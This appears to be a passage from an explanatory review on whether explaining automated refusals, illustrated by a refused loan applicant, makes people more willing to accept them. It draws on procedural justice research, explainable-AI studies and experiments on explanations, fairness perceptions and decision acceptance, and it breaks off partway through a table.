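# Does Explaining an AI Decision Make People More Willing to Accept a Refusal?

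## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as acceptance

Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, a job, a place or a benefit. Many of these decisions are adverse, meaning that they deny a person something she wanted or impose a burden on her. Lawmakers and researchers commonly expect people to take an adverse decision better when they learn the reasons for it. Psychologists were studying how people react to human decision-makers' procedures long before computer scientists began to explain algorithms. Both fields use "explanation" and "acceptance" to mean several different things, which causes much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

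Ms Doyle earns £30,000 a year and applies to her bank for a £12,000 loan. No employee reads the application. A program scores it, the score is too low, and the bank sends her a refusal. If she had earned £45,000, with everything else the same, the program would have approved the loan. Ms Doyle is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, as opposed to an official or employee who uses the system. Her bank could write to her in any of these six ways.

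| Type of explanation | The letter |
|---|---|
| No reason | We cannot offer you this loan. |
| Placebic | We cannot offer you this loan. We made the decision in line with our lending criteria. |
| General rule | We cannot offer you this loan. We compare each applicant's income and existing debts with the amount requested. |
| Causal | We cannot offer you this loan. Your income of £30,000 a year is too low for the amount you requested. |
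| Counterfactual | We cannot offer you this loan. With an income of £45,000 a year, and the rest of your application unchanged, you would have received it. |
| Purpose | We cannot offer you this loan. We screen applications to protect our customers from debts they cannot repay. |

### What each letter gives the applicant

The first five types follow an experiment on public administration. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) wrote a letter in which a German local authority tells a mother that it has no bilingual daycare place for her child, and they varied the reason given. In the placebic version, the authority adds only that it allocates places under the "applicable regulations". Every authority is supposed to follow the regulations, so the sentence looks like a reason but gives no information about the case. The idea comes from social psychologists,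 who attached empty justifications to everyday requests in experiments. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues later applied it to algorithms, using a program that recommends food.

A general rule is more informative. Ms Doyle learns that income and debts count, and that her marital status presumably does not, but she does not learn whether her income or her debts led to the refusal. A causal explanation identifies the facts of her case that produced the decision, so she can check them. If she has a second job that the bank left out, she has grounds to dispute the decision.

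A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which is also the source of the two incomes in Ms Doyle's case. They define it roughly as follows: the system returned the score p because a set of variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if V had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and every other variable had stayed the same, the system would have returned p′. Ideally the change from v to v′ is as small as possible, so that the letter describes the situation closest to the applicant's own in which the applicant succeeds.

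There are usually several such worlds. Ms Doyle might also have got a loan of £7,000 on her present income, or the full £12,000 after paying off a credit card. All these letters could be true, and the bank picks which to send. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single nearest one, and that the choice should consider what a person can change. Telling a woman of sixty that she would have got the loan at forty may be accurate, but it doesn't help her get one now.

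Causal and counterfactual explanations are closely related. If a low income caused the refusal, some higher income would have averted it. But they can emphasise different reasons for a refusal. In the causal version of the daycare letter, the authority points to a shortage of places at the centres the mother chose, whereas in the counterfactual version it points to her choice, since she might have had an offer had she considered centres further away. The two also differ in how much they disclose. Ms Doyle's counterfactual letter contains a target figure and her causal letter does not, so an experiment comparing them would vary the amount of information as well as the form of reasoning. Henning and Langenbach limited a related problem by opening both their causal and counterfactual letters with the same general rule.

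A purpose explanation states what the decision system is for, but not how it works. Marketing researchers call it "teleological". The working paper *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, from the business school INSEAD, presents it as an option for firms whose system is too complex to describe or is a trade secret. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* quotes the wording from a real online shopping platform. The standard message told customers that the company had blocked a purchase "due to customer-related issues". The researchers added one sentence: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers." MSI, which hosted a talk on the research, describes the standard message as placebic and the longer one as teleological. The two differ less than these labels suggest, because neither gives the customer a fact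 about her own case. The added sentence justifies having the system at all, so she can judge whether the system's aim is respectable but not whether the company applied it correctly to her.

None of the six letters determines contestability, which is whether the subject of a decision can challenge it and have it changed. A causal letter gives Ms Doyle grounds for a challenge, but she still needs someone at the bank with the power to reverse the refusal.

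### Where the explanation comes from

A bank can send an accurate causal letter only if somebody knows what produced the score. This is easy with some systems, such as a scorecard that adds points for income, subtracts points for debts and approves applications above a fixed total. Anyone with the card and the application can redo the sum, and that calculation is the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls such models interpretable. Their designers limit the model's form in advance, for instance by using only a handful of variables or by requiring that a higher income never lowers the score. Rudin treats interpretability as a matter of degree, with a meaning that varies by field.

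A system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. According to Rudin, this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The difference matters to Ms Doyle because a bank could end the secrecy by publishing its scorecard, but publishing a neural network's millions of parameters would not help her understand how it reached its decision.

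For opaque systems, engineers often build a simpler model that imitates the original and take the explanation from that. Rudin objects that the simpler model cannot be fully faithful, because if it matched the original everywhere, the bank could just use the simpler one. An explanatory model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even where their outputs agree, the two models may rely on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A refusal letter based on the simpler model could therefore name a factor that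 the original system did not use.

Explanations of deep networks give up completeness, and even some realism, to be intelligible. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends this as broadly the right approach to systems that are so hard to understand.

Counterfactuals partly avoid the dispute because the bank can produce one without explaining the program's internal workings. To find out what would have happened at £45,000, it changes that one entry and runs the program again. Wachter and colleagues therefore hold that a person can understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change without anyone opening the black box. The resulting statement is true of the program, but applicants may not notice that it describes only the present model with all else equal. If Ms Doyle reaches £45,000 by changing jobs, her length of employment changes too, and by then the bank may have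 changed the model.

A sentence giving the cause of a refusal reads the same whether it was taken from a scorecard or guessed from a model that imitates the real one. Ms Doyle sees only the sentence, so any effect it has on her does not depend on whether it is true.

### Five things that researchers measure as acceptance

Acceptance here means a person's willingness to live with a decision. Studies try to measure it in five ways, and only the last two or three come close.

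Many studies measure only how fair participants think a decision is. Henning and Langenbach asked participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, then averaged the two answers. The participants were rating a letter to someone else, so their answers measure what onlookers think of a refusal, which may differ from what Ms Doyle thinks of hers.

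Other studies measure trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI is short for explainable AI) adopts a definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The paper points out that experimenters have used the word "trust" for quite different measurements. One team counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, while another gave people a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm. The first team measured reliance, which is a behaviour, and only the second measured an attitude. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that definitions were often incomplete or missing. Reliance is also hard to apply to the subject of a decision,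 because Ms Doyle can't choose to ignore her refusal the way a doctor can ignore a program's advice.

Stated willingness to accept is a closer measure of acceptance. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) define acceptance as willingness to assent to, receive or agree with what an AI system decides, and measure it with three questions. They use three more to measure intention to use the system again. A person can easily have one without the other. Ms Doyle might accept the refusal as correct and resolve never to apply to that bank again, or think it outrageous and reapply next month because no other bank has a branch in her town. The same participants also answered separate questions about fairness and trust, so readers can see where the answers differ.

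Conduct is whether people complain, appeal, reapply or comply. The shopping platform's researchers counted how many customers contacted support after a blocked purchase. What people can do depends on the decision. A court or tax office needs the losing party to comply with an order. The bank needs nothing further from Ms Doyle, so the visible conduct after a loan refusal is mostly complaints and reapplications.

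One of these measures can change without the next one changing. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) stresses that questionnaires record people's perception of their own trust, and people do not always act as they report. Scharowski and colleagues describe the link between attitude and behaviour as probabilistic. A more favourable attitude makes the matching behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect what a person does. A refused applicant faces more ordinary obstacles, since an appeal takes an evening and she may expect to lose it.

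A good explanation can improve someone's attitude to a refusal and also make them more likely to contest it. Suppose Ms Doyle finds the causal letter frank and rates the bank as fairer for it, but the letter also shows her that the bank has overlooked her second job, so she appeals. The explanation raised acceptance as measured by the questionnaire but lowered it as measured by the count of appeals. The reverse can happen with a purpose letter. Complaints may fall because the letter satisfies people or merely because it gives them nothing definite to complain about, and a fall in complaints is consistent with either.

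### Four kinds of fairness

Studies of algorithms have borrowed four kinds of fairness from research on organisations. Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, such as whether Ms Doyle got what someone in her position should get, compared with other applicants. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision was reached. Esch and colleagues say its ingredients include consistency, accurate information, lack of bias, and the chance to be heard or to have errors corrected. Interpersonal fairness is respectful treatment, so a curt letter can be unfair in this sense even when the decision is right. Informational fairness is how adequate and truthful the explanation seems to the person who receives it. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) uses an older scheme with three kinds, which combines respectful treatment and adequate explanation as "interactional"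 justice.

An explanation belongs most directly under the informational heading, but a causal letter also bears on the procedure, because it discloses the criteria, and on the outcome, because it lets Ms Doyle judge whether she deserved the loan. The scales also overlap. Esch and colleagues count transparency as part of procedural fairness, while the scheme that Lindermayr and colleagues use puts adequate explanation under interactional justice. Two studies could therefore find the same reaction to the same letter and report it under different names.

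When researchers measure any of the four by asking people, they are measuring perceptions. Computer scientists usually use "fairness" to mean a property that an auditor can calculate from the system's outputs, such as demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. Lindermayr and colleagues stress that a system can pass such a test and still seem unjust to the people it refuses.

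Legitimacy, too, can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should obey it. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker actually has that right. Perceived legitimacy has practical value. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, cites earlier research finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just. But people can perceive a process as legitimate when it isn't. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal human oversight lends legitimacy to a seriously flawed algorithmic process. A refusal letter could have a similar effect. If the bank's program misreads incomes, a warm paragraph about protecting customers from debt may make its refusal of Ms Doyle seem more legitimate without giving it any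 more right to refuse her. The surveys measure belief, so they can't establish whether it has that right.

### The causal chain

The claim that explanations make refusals acceptable involves two steps. First, Ms Doyle judges how fair the bank's procedure was, including the letter it sent her. Second, that judgment affects how far she accepts the refusal. Psychologists call the second step the fair process effect, meaning that people who think a process is fair tend to react better to its result. Some researchers add a step between perceived fairness and acceptance. Esch and colleagues assume that perceived fairness first builds trust, which then leads to acceptance and the intention to use the system.

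Because the steps come in sequence, their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers on a seven-point scale, that a better letter raises perceived fairness by 0.5 points, and each extra point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points. The letter then raises acceptance by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The total effect can be small even when the second step is strong, if the first is weak, so measuring only one step isn't enough to determine it.

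Outcome favourability, or how far a decision matches what the person wanted, affects both acceptance and the judgment of the procedure. Few people need persuading to accept a loan, and approved applicants tend to find the same scoring program fairer than Ms Doyle does. Experiments have since measured each of these links and generally found that the outcome has the largest effect. If a survey finds that people who think the process fair also accept its decisions, the result may therefore partly reflect who got the decision they wanted. To separate the effects of procedure and outcome, an experimenter has to vary them independently. Studies in which everyone is refused avoid the confusion by holding the outcome fixed, but they cannot show how much a good letter makes up for losing the loan.

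Lindermayr and colleagues allow that acceptance can also reinforce or revise judgments of fairness over time. For example, an applicant who has come to accept a refusal may later remember the process as fairer than she found it at the time. Most studies would miss this because they question people only once, minutes after the decision.

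## Fair treatment and bad news from human decision-makers

Until the 1970s, psychologists who studied fairness looked mainly at what people got. Equity theory, for example, holds that workers compare their pay and effort with those of others. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker also studied how outcomes were decided. In laboratory versions of legal disputes, reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975), they compared procedures that let the parties present their own case with procedures that left the evidence to the judge. Participants tended to prefer presenting their own case, and to react better to the verdict when they had done so. This work separated two kinds of influence, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) describe in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*. Process control is how far people can present evidence before the decision, and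 decision control is whether they have any say in the decision itself. Ms Doyle had a little process control when she filled in the bank's form, but no decision control.

Later researchers added to the list of what makes a procedure seem fair. In 1980 Leventhal and colleagues proposed six criteria, including consistency, accurate information, representation of everyone concerned and adherence to ethical standards. A few years later, Bies added interactional justice, which covers explanations. A bank's scoring program might meet several of Leventhal's criteria even if the bank sent no letter, since the program applies the same rule to everyone. But Ms Doyle cannot observe this, so the letter is also her main evidence about the rest of the procedure.

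Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) list research that links people's judgments of procedural fairness to whether they accept authority, support political institutions, obey laws and comply with mediated agreements. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, the fairness of the outcome better predicts how satisfied people are with the result, while the fairness of the procedure better predicts what they think of the institution. If this pattern held for Ms Doyle, a fair procedure would improve her opinion of the bank more than her opinion of the refusal.

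### Three accounts of why process matters

Thibaut and Walker's own explanation is that people want control over the result. They want to present their case because they expect to do better that way, and a procedure that lets them present it is in their long-term interest even if they lose this time. If this is the full explanation, a procedure should stop mattering once people realise it cannot affect what they get.

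In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler offered an alternative, the group-value model, which they later developed into a relational model. According to this model, people read their treatment as a sign of their standing. An official who listens and gives reasons shows someone that she is a respected member of the group the official represents. If so, treatment should matter less to people who do not care about that group. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reviews several correlational studies that found this pattern. Among people who did not identify with the authority's group, acceptance was linked less strongly to procedural fairness and more strongly to the favourability of the outcome.

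The third account starts from uncertainty. Someone who submits to an authority risks exploitation and usually cannot tell whether the decision was correct. Ms Doyle, for example, does not know who else applied or how many of them repaid. The authority's behaviour is easier to see, so people use it to decide whether to trust the authority and go along with the result. Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, call this shortcut a "fairness heuristic".

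Which account is right affects what a refusal letter should say. If people want control, the letter should help Ms Doyle correct an error or succeed next time. If they want standing, care and courtesy may matter more than the figures. If they are unsure whether to trust the bank, the letter has to be good evidence that the bank is honest and competent, and a vague letter could make them trust the bank less.

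The accounts can all be true at once. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, compared three possible processes among people who had taken a grievance to a third party. All three helped explain how fair people thought the procedure was, whether they had won, lost or compromised, except that control over the result did not explain the judgments of those who had won. How the third party carried out the procedure was also a key influence, so the same formal procedure could seem fair or unfair depending on who ran it.

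The effect can depend on the decision-maker's reputation. Ståhl and colleagues asked 128 students in Sweden to imagine competing with a colleague from another department for an attractive project. A senior manager from the rival department would choose between them. The researchers independently varied whether the manager had a reputation for favouring his own department, whether the two candidates could argue their case, and who got the project. The chance to argue made students more willing to accept the decision when the manager had a reputation for being unbiased, but it made no difference when he had a reputation for favouritism. In a second experiment, the researchers found the same pattern in people's intentions to protest.

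This result doesn't settle which account is right, because a biased manager's invitation to speak offers neither influence nor respect, and gives no reason to trust him. But it limits how much an institution can expect to gain from improving its procedure. People who already think a bank's program discriminates against them may give the bank no credit for a better refusal letter.

### When the outcome is bad

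Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main claim is that procedures and outcomes interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose applicants rate their willingness to keep dealing with the bank on a seven-point scale. The averages in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe.

| | Loan approved | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure | 6.0 | 5.0 |
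| Unfair procedure | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A fair procedure raises goodwill toward the bank by only 0.5 points among people who got the loan, but by 2.5 points among those who were refused. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 2.0 points. Comparing outcomes instead gives the same figure, because a refusal lowers goodwill by 3.0 points after an unfair procedure and by 1.0 point after a fair one. Saying that process matters most when the outcome is bad is therefore equivalent to saying that a fair process softens a bad outcome.

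One explanation comes from Folger's referent cognitions theory. People who lose imagine how things might have gone otherwise. If the procedure was careless rather than careful, they can more easily imagine having won under a proper one, and this makes them resentful. Another explanation draws on attribution theory, which concerns how people assign causes. People look harder for a cause when something goes badly, and a faulty procedure gives them somebody to blame.

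Brockner and Wiesenfeld gathered results from 45 independent samples and most often found this pattern. The settings included layoffs, a pay freeze, a smoking ban, arbitration hearings and job applications. Most of the studies came from the United States, but the pattern also appeared in one German, two Hong Kong and four Dutch samples. Their review included raw data and unpublished manuscripts, which reduces the risk that they saw only studies that found the pattern.

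The review is weaker evidence about the size of the interaction. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results into an average effect, because the studies measured too many different reactions. Their detailed table covers studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. Part of the interaction may also come from the scales, since people who got what they wanted already give ratings near the top, and those ratings can't rise much further.

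They report that the interaction was sometimes reversed when studies measured how people evaluated themselves. This may be because the result of a fair test is harder to dismiss. Ms Doyle can blame the bank if it assessed her carelessly, but a refusal that follows a thorough assessment and comes with exact reasons is stronger evidence about her own finances. A better procedure might then improve her opinion of the bank but lower her opinion of herself.

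### A pay cut explained well and badly

Few of the early field studies measured what people did as well as what they thought. In the best known of those that did, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), the management researcher Jerald Greenberg studied three American factories that made small mechanical parts and had the same parent company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut wages by 15% for ten weeks in two of the factories instead of laying people off. The third factory did not depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay.

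A random draw decided which of the two factories got a full explanation. There, the company president met the workers for about 90 minutes. He showed charts of the company's cash flow, said that everyone would take the same cut, expressed regret several times and answered questions for about an hour. In the other factory, a vice president held a 15-minute meeting. He mentioned the lost contracts, did not apologise and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Greenberg later showed recordings of both meetings to 112 students, and nearly all agreed that the president had given more information and shown more remorse.

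Staff from headquarters, who did not know what Greenberg expected, estimated theft by counting the stock every week. The theft rate was the percentage of tools and supplies that waste, sales, ordinary use and depreciation could not account for. The factories' rates did not differ significantly before or after the pay cut. These were the averages during the pay cut:

| Factory | Stock unaccounted for | Workers who resigned |
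|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, poor explanation | 8.9% | 12 of 52 |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 5% or fewer |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 5% or fewer |

Compared with the factory that kept its pay, losses were 5.2 percentage points higher after the poor explanation and 2.0 points higher after the full one. The extra theft was therefore about 60% lower with the full explanation. Workers' ratings of how fair their pay was differed even more. On a scale from 20 to 90, they fell from about 57 to 40 after the poor explanation, but only from about 61 to 60 after the full one. So workers who considered their reduced pay nearly as fair as before still seem to have stolen more than usual, which is a reason not to infer conduct from ratings.

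The study is closer to an experiment than most field research, but it is not a proper one because each condition had only one factory. Greenberg analysed ten weekly figures per factory, which can show that the factories differed during the pay cut but not that the meetings caused the difference. He acknowledges that the workforces might have differed in their norms about stealing or in how much they believed the promise that the cut was temporary. He also had theft figures only for whole factories, so he could not check whether the workers who felt most underpaid were the ones who stole.

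The result is also hard to apply to refusal letters because the president differed from the vice president in several ways. He gave more information, but he also apologised, stayed longer, answered more questions and held a higher rank, and Greenberg could not separate the effects of these differences. In a later laboratory experiment, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, participants received fair or unfair pay for a clerical task. Greenberg independently varied how valid the method for measuring their performance was and how sensitively the experimenter treated them, then observed whether they took money that was not theirs. Each factor interacted with pay, and people stole most when unfair pay came with unfair procedures. The experiment measured actual behaviour, and it suggests that sound methods and considerate treatment each have their own effect, though a form letter can convey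 sound methods more easily than considerate treatment.

### Litigants and dismissed workers

In some American federal courts, people in a contract or injury dispute must first go to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and makes an award. Either side can reject the award and go to trial, so accepting it is a choice with money at stake. Lind, Kulik and colleagues examined this choice in two studies of individuals and companies. Litigants who thought the procedure was fair were much more likely to accept the award. Their judgment of the procedure predicted their choice better than the award did, whether the researchers measured the award objectively or used the litigants' own opinion of it. Much or all of the award's influence seemed to come through judgments of the procedure. Companies relied on those judgments about as heavily as individuals did.

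These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned litigants to good and bad hearings. A litigant who hated the award may have thought worse of the hearing as a result. The researchers allowed for that in their analysis, but they assumed that litigants judged the procedure before choosing whether to accept the award. The link may also have a practical explanation. If the arbitrator ignored half the evidence, the award was probably worse, and a trial might well correct it. Someone who rejects that award could be making a sensible estimate of her chances rather than acting on hurt feelings. Likewise, a careless letter gives Ms Doyle some evidence of a careless decision.

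Lind, Greenberg and two other colleagues studied a similar question about dismissal in *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), which reports interviews with nearly a thousand people who had recently lost their jobs. Whether workers claimed that their dismissal was wrongful correlated strongly with how they felt their employer had treated them at the time, and less strongly with the money they expected to gain from a claim. The finding gives employers a selfish reason to explain dismissals properly. But it too is a correlation, and it relies on workers' memories, so someone who has already hired a lawyer may well remember the last conversation with her manager as colder than it was.

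Questioning the same people more than once can reduce this problem. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, argued that earlier research had not shown that judgments of procedure cause people to see an institution as legitimate. Using repeated surveys during a large land-use dispute, she found that people's assessments of procedural fairness were related to their trust in the authority and their willingness to accept the outcome. Repeated surveys help establish which attitude came first, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a general liking for the authority, drives both.

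### Excuses and justifications

In *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) meta-analysed 54 independent samples from research on explanations. They examined the effect of giving any explanation separately from the effect of giving an adequate one. They also looked at how fair people thought the decision was and whether they afterwards cooperated, retaliated or withdrew, for example by leaving. Explanations strongly affected both the fairness judgments and the other responses. Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, as the interaction in the table of loan decisions would predict.

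The effect of an adequate explanation is harder to establish than the effect of giving any explanation at all. An experimenter can decide who gets an explanation, but its adequacy is often the recipient's own rating. Greenberg's questionnaire, for example, asked workers how adequate they found the account of their pay. A worker who is already angry may rate the explanation as poor and also slack off, so poor ratings and slacking off would correlate even if the explanation changed nothing.

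Shaw and colleagues also found that excuses worked better than justifications. In an excuse, the decision-maker denies full responsibility, usually by pointing to circumstances that left no choice. In a justification, she accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. The researchers had predicted differences of this kind from Folger and Cropanzano's fairness theory, which holds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. People ask whether they would have been better off otherwise, whether the decision-maker could have acted differently, and whether she should have. A good excuse settles the matter by showing that she could not have acted differently, while a justification concedes that she had a choice and leaves room to argue about whether it was right.

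On this division, the purpose letter to Ms Doyle is a justification, because the bank defends its screening as a way of protecting customers. An excuse might be "our regulator does not allow us to lend this much on your income". The causal letter is neither, since it states a fact but leaves open whether the bank had to treat that fact as decisive. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on employee benefits, reported the meta-analysis's practical advice for managers, with the condition that people must find the excuse believable. If an excuse only has to be believable, managers can also use it to manipulate people. A bank that blames its program would be offering a weak excuse, because the bank chose the program.

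Explanations also had larger effects where the decision affected people's material interests, their relationship with the decision-maker or their sense of right and wrong. A refused loan affects Ms Doyle's material interests. Whether it affects her relationship with her bank depends on how far she thinks she has one. The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 1986 and 2001, and they mostly concern people explaining decisions to other people, often to employees they see regularly.

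### Police officers with a script

The studies of litigants and dismissed workers measure how fair people think a procedure is. An institution can directly change only the procedure, not people's opinion of it, so it needs to know what effect changing the procedure has. Police forces have tested such changes on a large scale.

In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations, each involving some 300 to 400 drivers, to either usual practice or a scripted version. The usual stop lasted about 20 seconds, and *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, reports that officers said little beyond how to blow into the device. Each part of the script corresponds to an ingredient of procedural fairness. Officers said that they had chosen the driver at random (neutrality), explained how many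 people die on the roads (good motives), invited the driver's views (participation) and treated the driver with respect.

Drivers then answered a survey. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the trial as promising and reports significant improvements in views of the police, satisfaction, views on drink-driving and compliance. The researchers assigned the operations at random, so the script very likely caused the improvements. However, drivers reported their own compliance, and nobody followed up to see whether they drank less before driving. A conversation about road deaths might also change drivers' views on drink-driving by informing them, whether or not they thought the officer was fair. And a breath test is hardly an adverse decision for a sober driver, who loses only a minute.

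MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, repeated the experiment in Scotland, with officers conveying the same principles in speech and in writing. General trust in the police and their perceived legitimacy did not improve, and drivers' satisfaction with the encounter and trust in the officers fell relative to places where police carried on as before. This does not invalidate the Australian result, but it makes it hard to assume the script works wherever an institution adopts it. Shapiro and Brett's finding about who carries out the procedure offers one possible reason, since drivers can usually tell when an officer is reciting lines he does not care for. Scottish traffic officers may also have been courteous enough already that the script mainly made stops longer.

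Both trials show that changing a procedure can change what people say about it, in either direction, but neither shows whether it changes what they do. Greenberg's laboratory experiment on theft remains better evidence about behavior, although it involved small sums and participants who would never deal with the experimenter again.

### Officials who have to refuse

*Will citizens take no for an answer?* (Esaiasson, 2010) is the study closest to Ms Doyle's situation. It reports two experiments with written scenarios in which an official makes a decision that goes against a citizen. Only the official's conduct varied. People were more willing to accept the decision when the official behaved better and when they thought the official had treated the citizen fairly, but this perception mattered much more than the official's actual conduct.

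That gap matters to any institution that hopes to win acceptance through better procedures, because officials control their conduct but not how people see it. Even if perceived fairness is strongly linked to acceptance, the institution gains little if its conduct barely changes those perceptions. Perceived fairness may also affect acceptance less than it appears to, because people who reject a decision look for fault in how it was made.

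Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, found evidence of that. They asked Swedish adults to imagine that politicians were about to make it easier for foreigners to settle in the country, a proposal that 52% of the participants favoured and 33% opposed. In some versions of the story, the politicians followed the public debate before they decided. In others, they also explained their reasons in one extra sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether the politicians went ahead or backed down. Listening and explaining increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, as long as participants believed that the politicians had really paid attention. But those who disliked the decision were much less likely to believe this, even though everyone in the same condition had read the same account of what the politicians did. The researchers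 then followed residents through a real local controversy and found that those who disliked the outcome were again reluctant to believe that the politicians had listened.

Shaw and colleagues found that explanations help most after bad outcomes. This can be true even though losers refuse to give credit for explanations, because a person who loses has more to gain from a convincing explanation but is also harder to convince. Which tendency is stronger probably varies with the decision. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues argue that for policy decisions the outcome matters much more than any procedure a government can arrange.

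In the 2010 experiments, Esaiasson also asked whether people thought the citizen had a moral right to a favourable decision. Those who thought so were less likely to accept the refusal, regardless of how the official behaved. An example would be a mother who believes every child is entitled to a daycare place and gets a letter from the local authority saying it has none.

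## How much the outcome outweighs the process

In 2009, a group of Swedish researchers reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those looked at whether people accepted the decision. The group then ran its own experiments. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, online 2016, print 2019) reports 27 main comparisons and a later check on a national sample.

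### The path model

The model uses arrows to connect procedure, outcome, perceived fairness and acceptance. The last column gives the researchers' estimates of each arrow's strength, based on data from their first experiment.

| Path | Influence | In Ms Doyle's case | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Procedure on perceived fairness | A better letter makes the bank's process seem fairer | 0.285 |
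| B | Perceived fairness on acceptance | If she thinks the process fair, she accepts its result more readily | 0.378 |
| C | Outcome on perceived fairness | The refusal makes the same process seem less fair | 0.196 |
| D | Outcome on acceptance | She resents the refusal however fair she finds the process | 0.323 |
| E | Procedure on acceptance, by any other route | The letter changes her acceptance but not her view of the process | −0.011 |

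People can prefer an outcome for unselfish reasons. Someone without a car may oppose a congestion charge because it burdens poor drivers, and she gets an unfavourable outcome if the council adopts the charge.

If the bank surveyed its applicants, it would probably find that those who think its process is fair are more willing to accept its decisions. This link is path B, and the bank cannot act on it directly. The bank can change its letter, but the letter's effect on acceptance through perceived fairness is only A × B.

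A survey can also exaggerate B, because a refusal lowers both perceived fairness (C) and acceptance (D). The field's vocabulary has made these mistakes easier to make. Lind and Tyler admitted in their 1988 book that they often called procedural justice high or low when they meant that people felt the process was fair or unfair.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station. The participants imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from its schools. They said which result they preferred, then read that the ban had passed or failed, and that either residents voting in a referendum or expert administrators had made the decision. Finally, they rated how fairly the decision had been made and how willing they were to accept and comply with it.

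The effect of a referendum, compared with a decision by experts, works out as follows:

- Through perceived fairness: 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108
- Adding path E: 0.108 − 0.011 = 0.097

The effect of getting the preferred result is about four times as large:

- Through perceived fairness: 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074
- Adding path D: 0.074 + 0.323 = 0.397

These numbers are fractions of the rating scale. On the original seven-point scale, which has six steps, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, and the preferred result raised it by about 2.4.

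A researcher who had measured only path B would have reported 0.378, nearly four times what the referendum achieved. That figure is the difference in acceptance between someone who thinks the process completely unfair and someone who thinks it completely fair, and no authority can move people that far. The referendum let residents decide for themselves, which the researchers consider probably the most effective procedure a government has for winning acceptance, yet it moved perceived fairness by only 0.285 of the scale.

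The estimate of path B is weaker than the others because nobody can randomly assign people to believe a process is fair. Esaiasson and colleagues assume that perceived fairness affects acceptance and not the reverse, which they concede is probably too simple. They chose this assumption because it favours the theory they were criticising. The totals of 0.097 and 0.397 don't depend on the assumption because they compare randomly assigned groups.

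### Twenty-seven comparisons

Eighteen of the comparisons used written scenarios like the one about religious symbols. The other nine took place in Swedish high schools, where the researchers gave each class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. Students stated their preferences before and after discussing the choice for about twenty minutes. The class then decided by a procedure that the researchers had drawn at random.

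In one of these comparisons, the experimenters either respected the class's vote or favoured the losing side by making everyone vote again. Respecting the vote raised acceptance by 0.135, the largest effect of any procedure in the classrooms, while getting the preferred result raised it by 0.249. In another comparison, an expert made the decision and only some classes could discuss the proposal beforehand. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

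The averages below come from the estimates that Esaiasson and colleagues list for each comparison.

| | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
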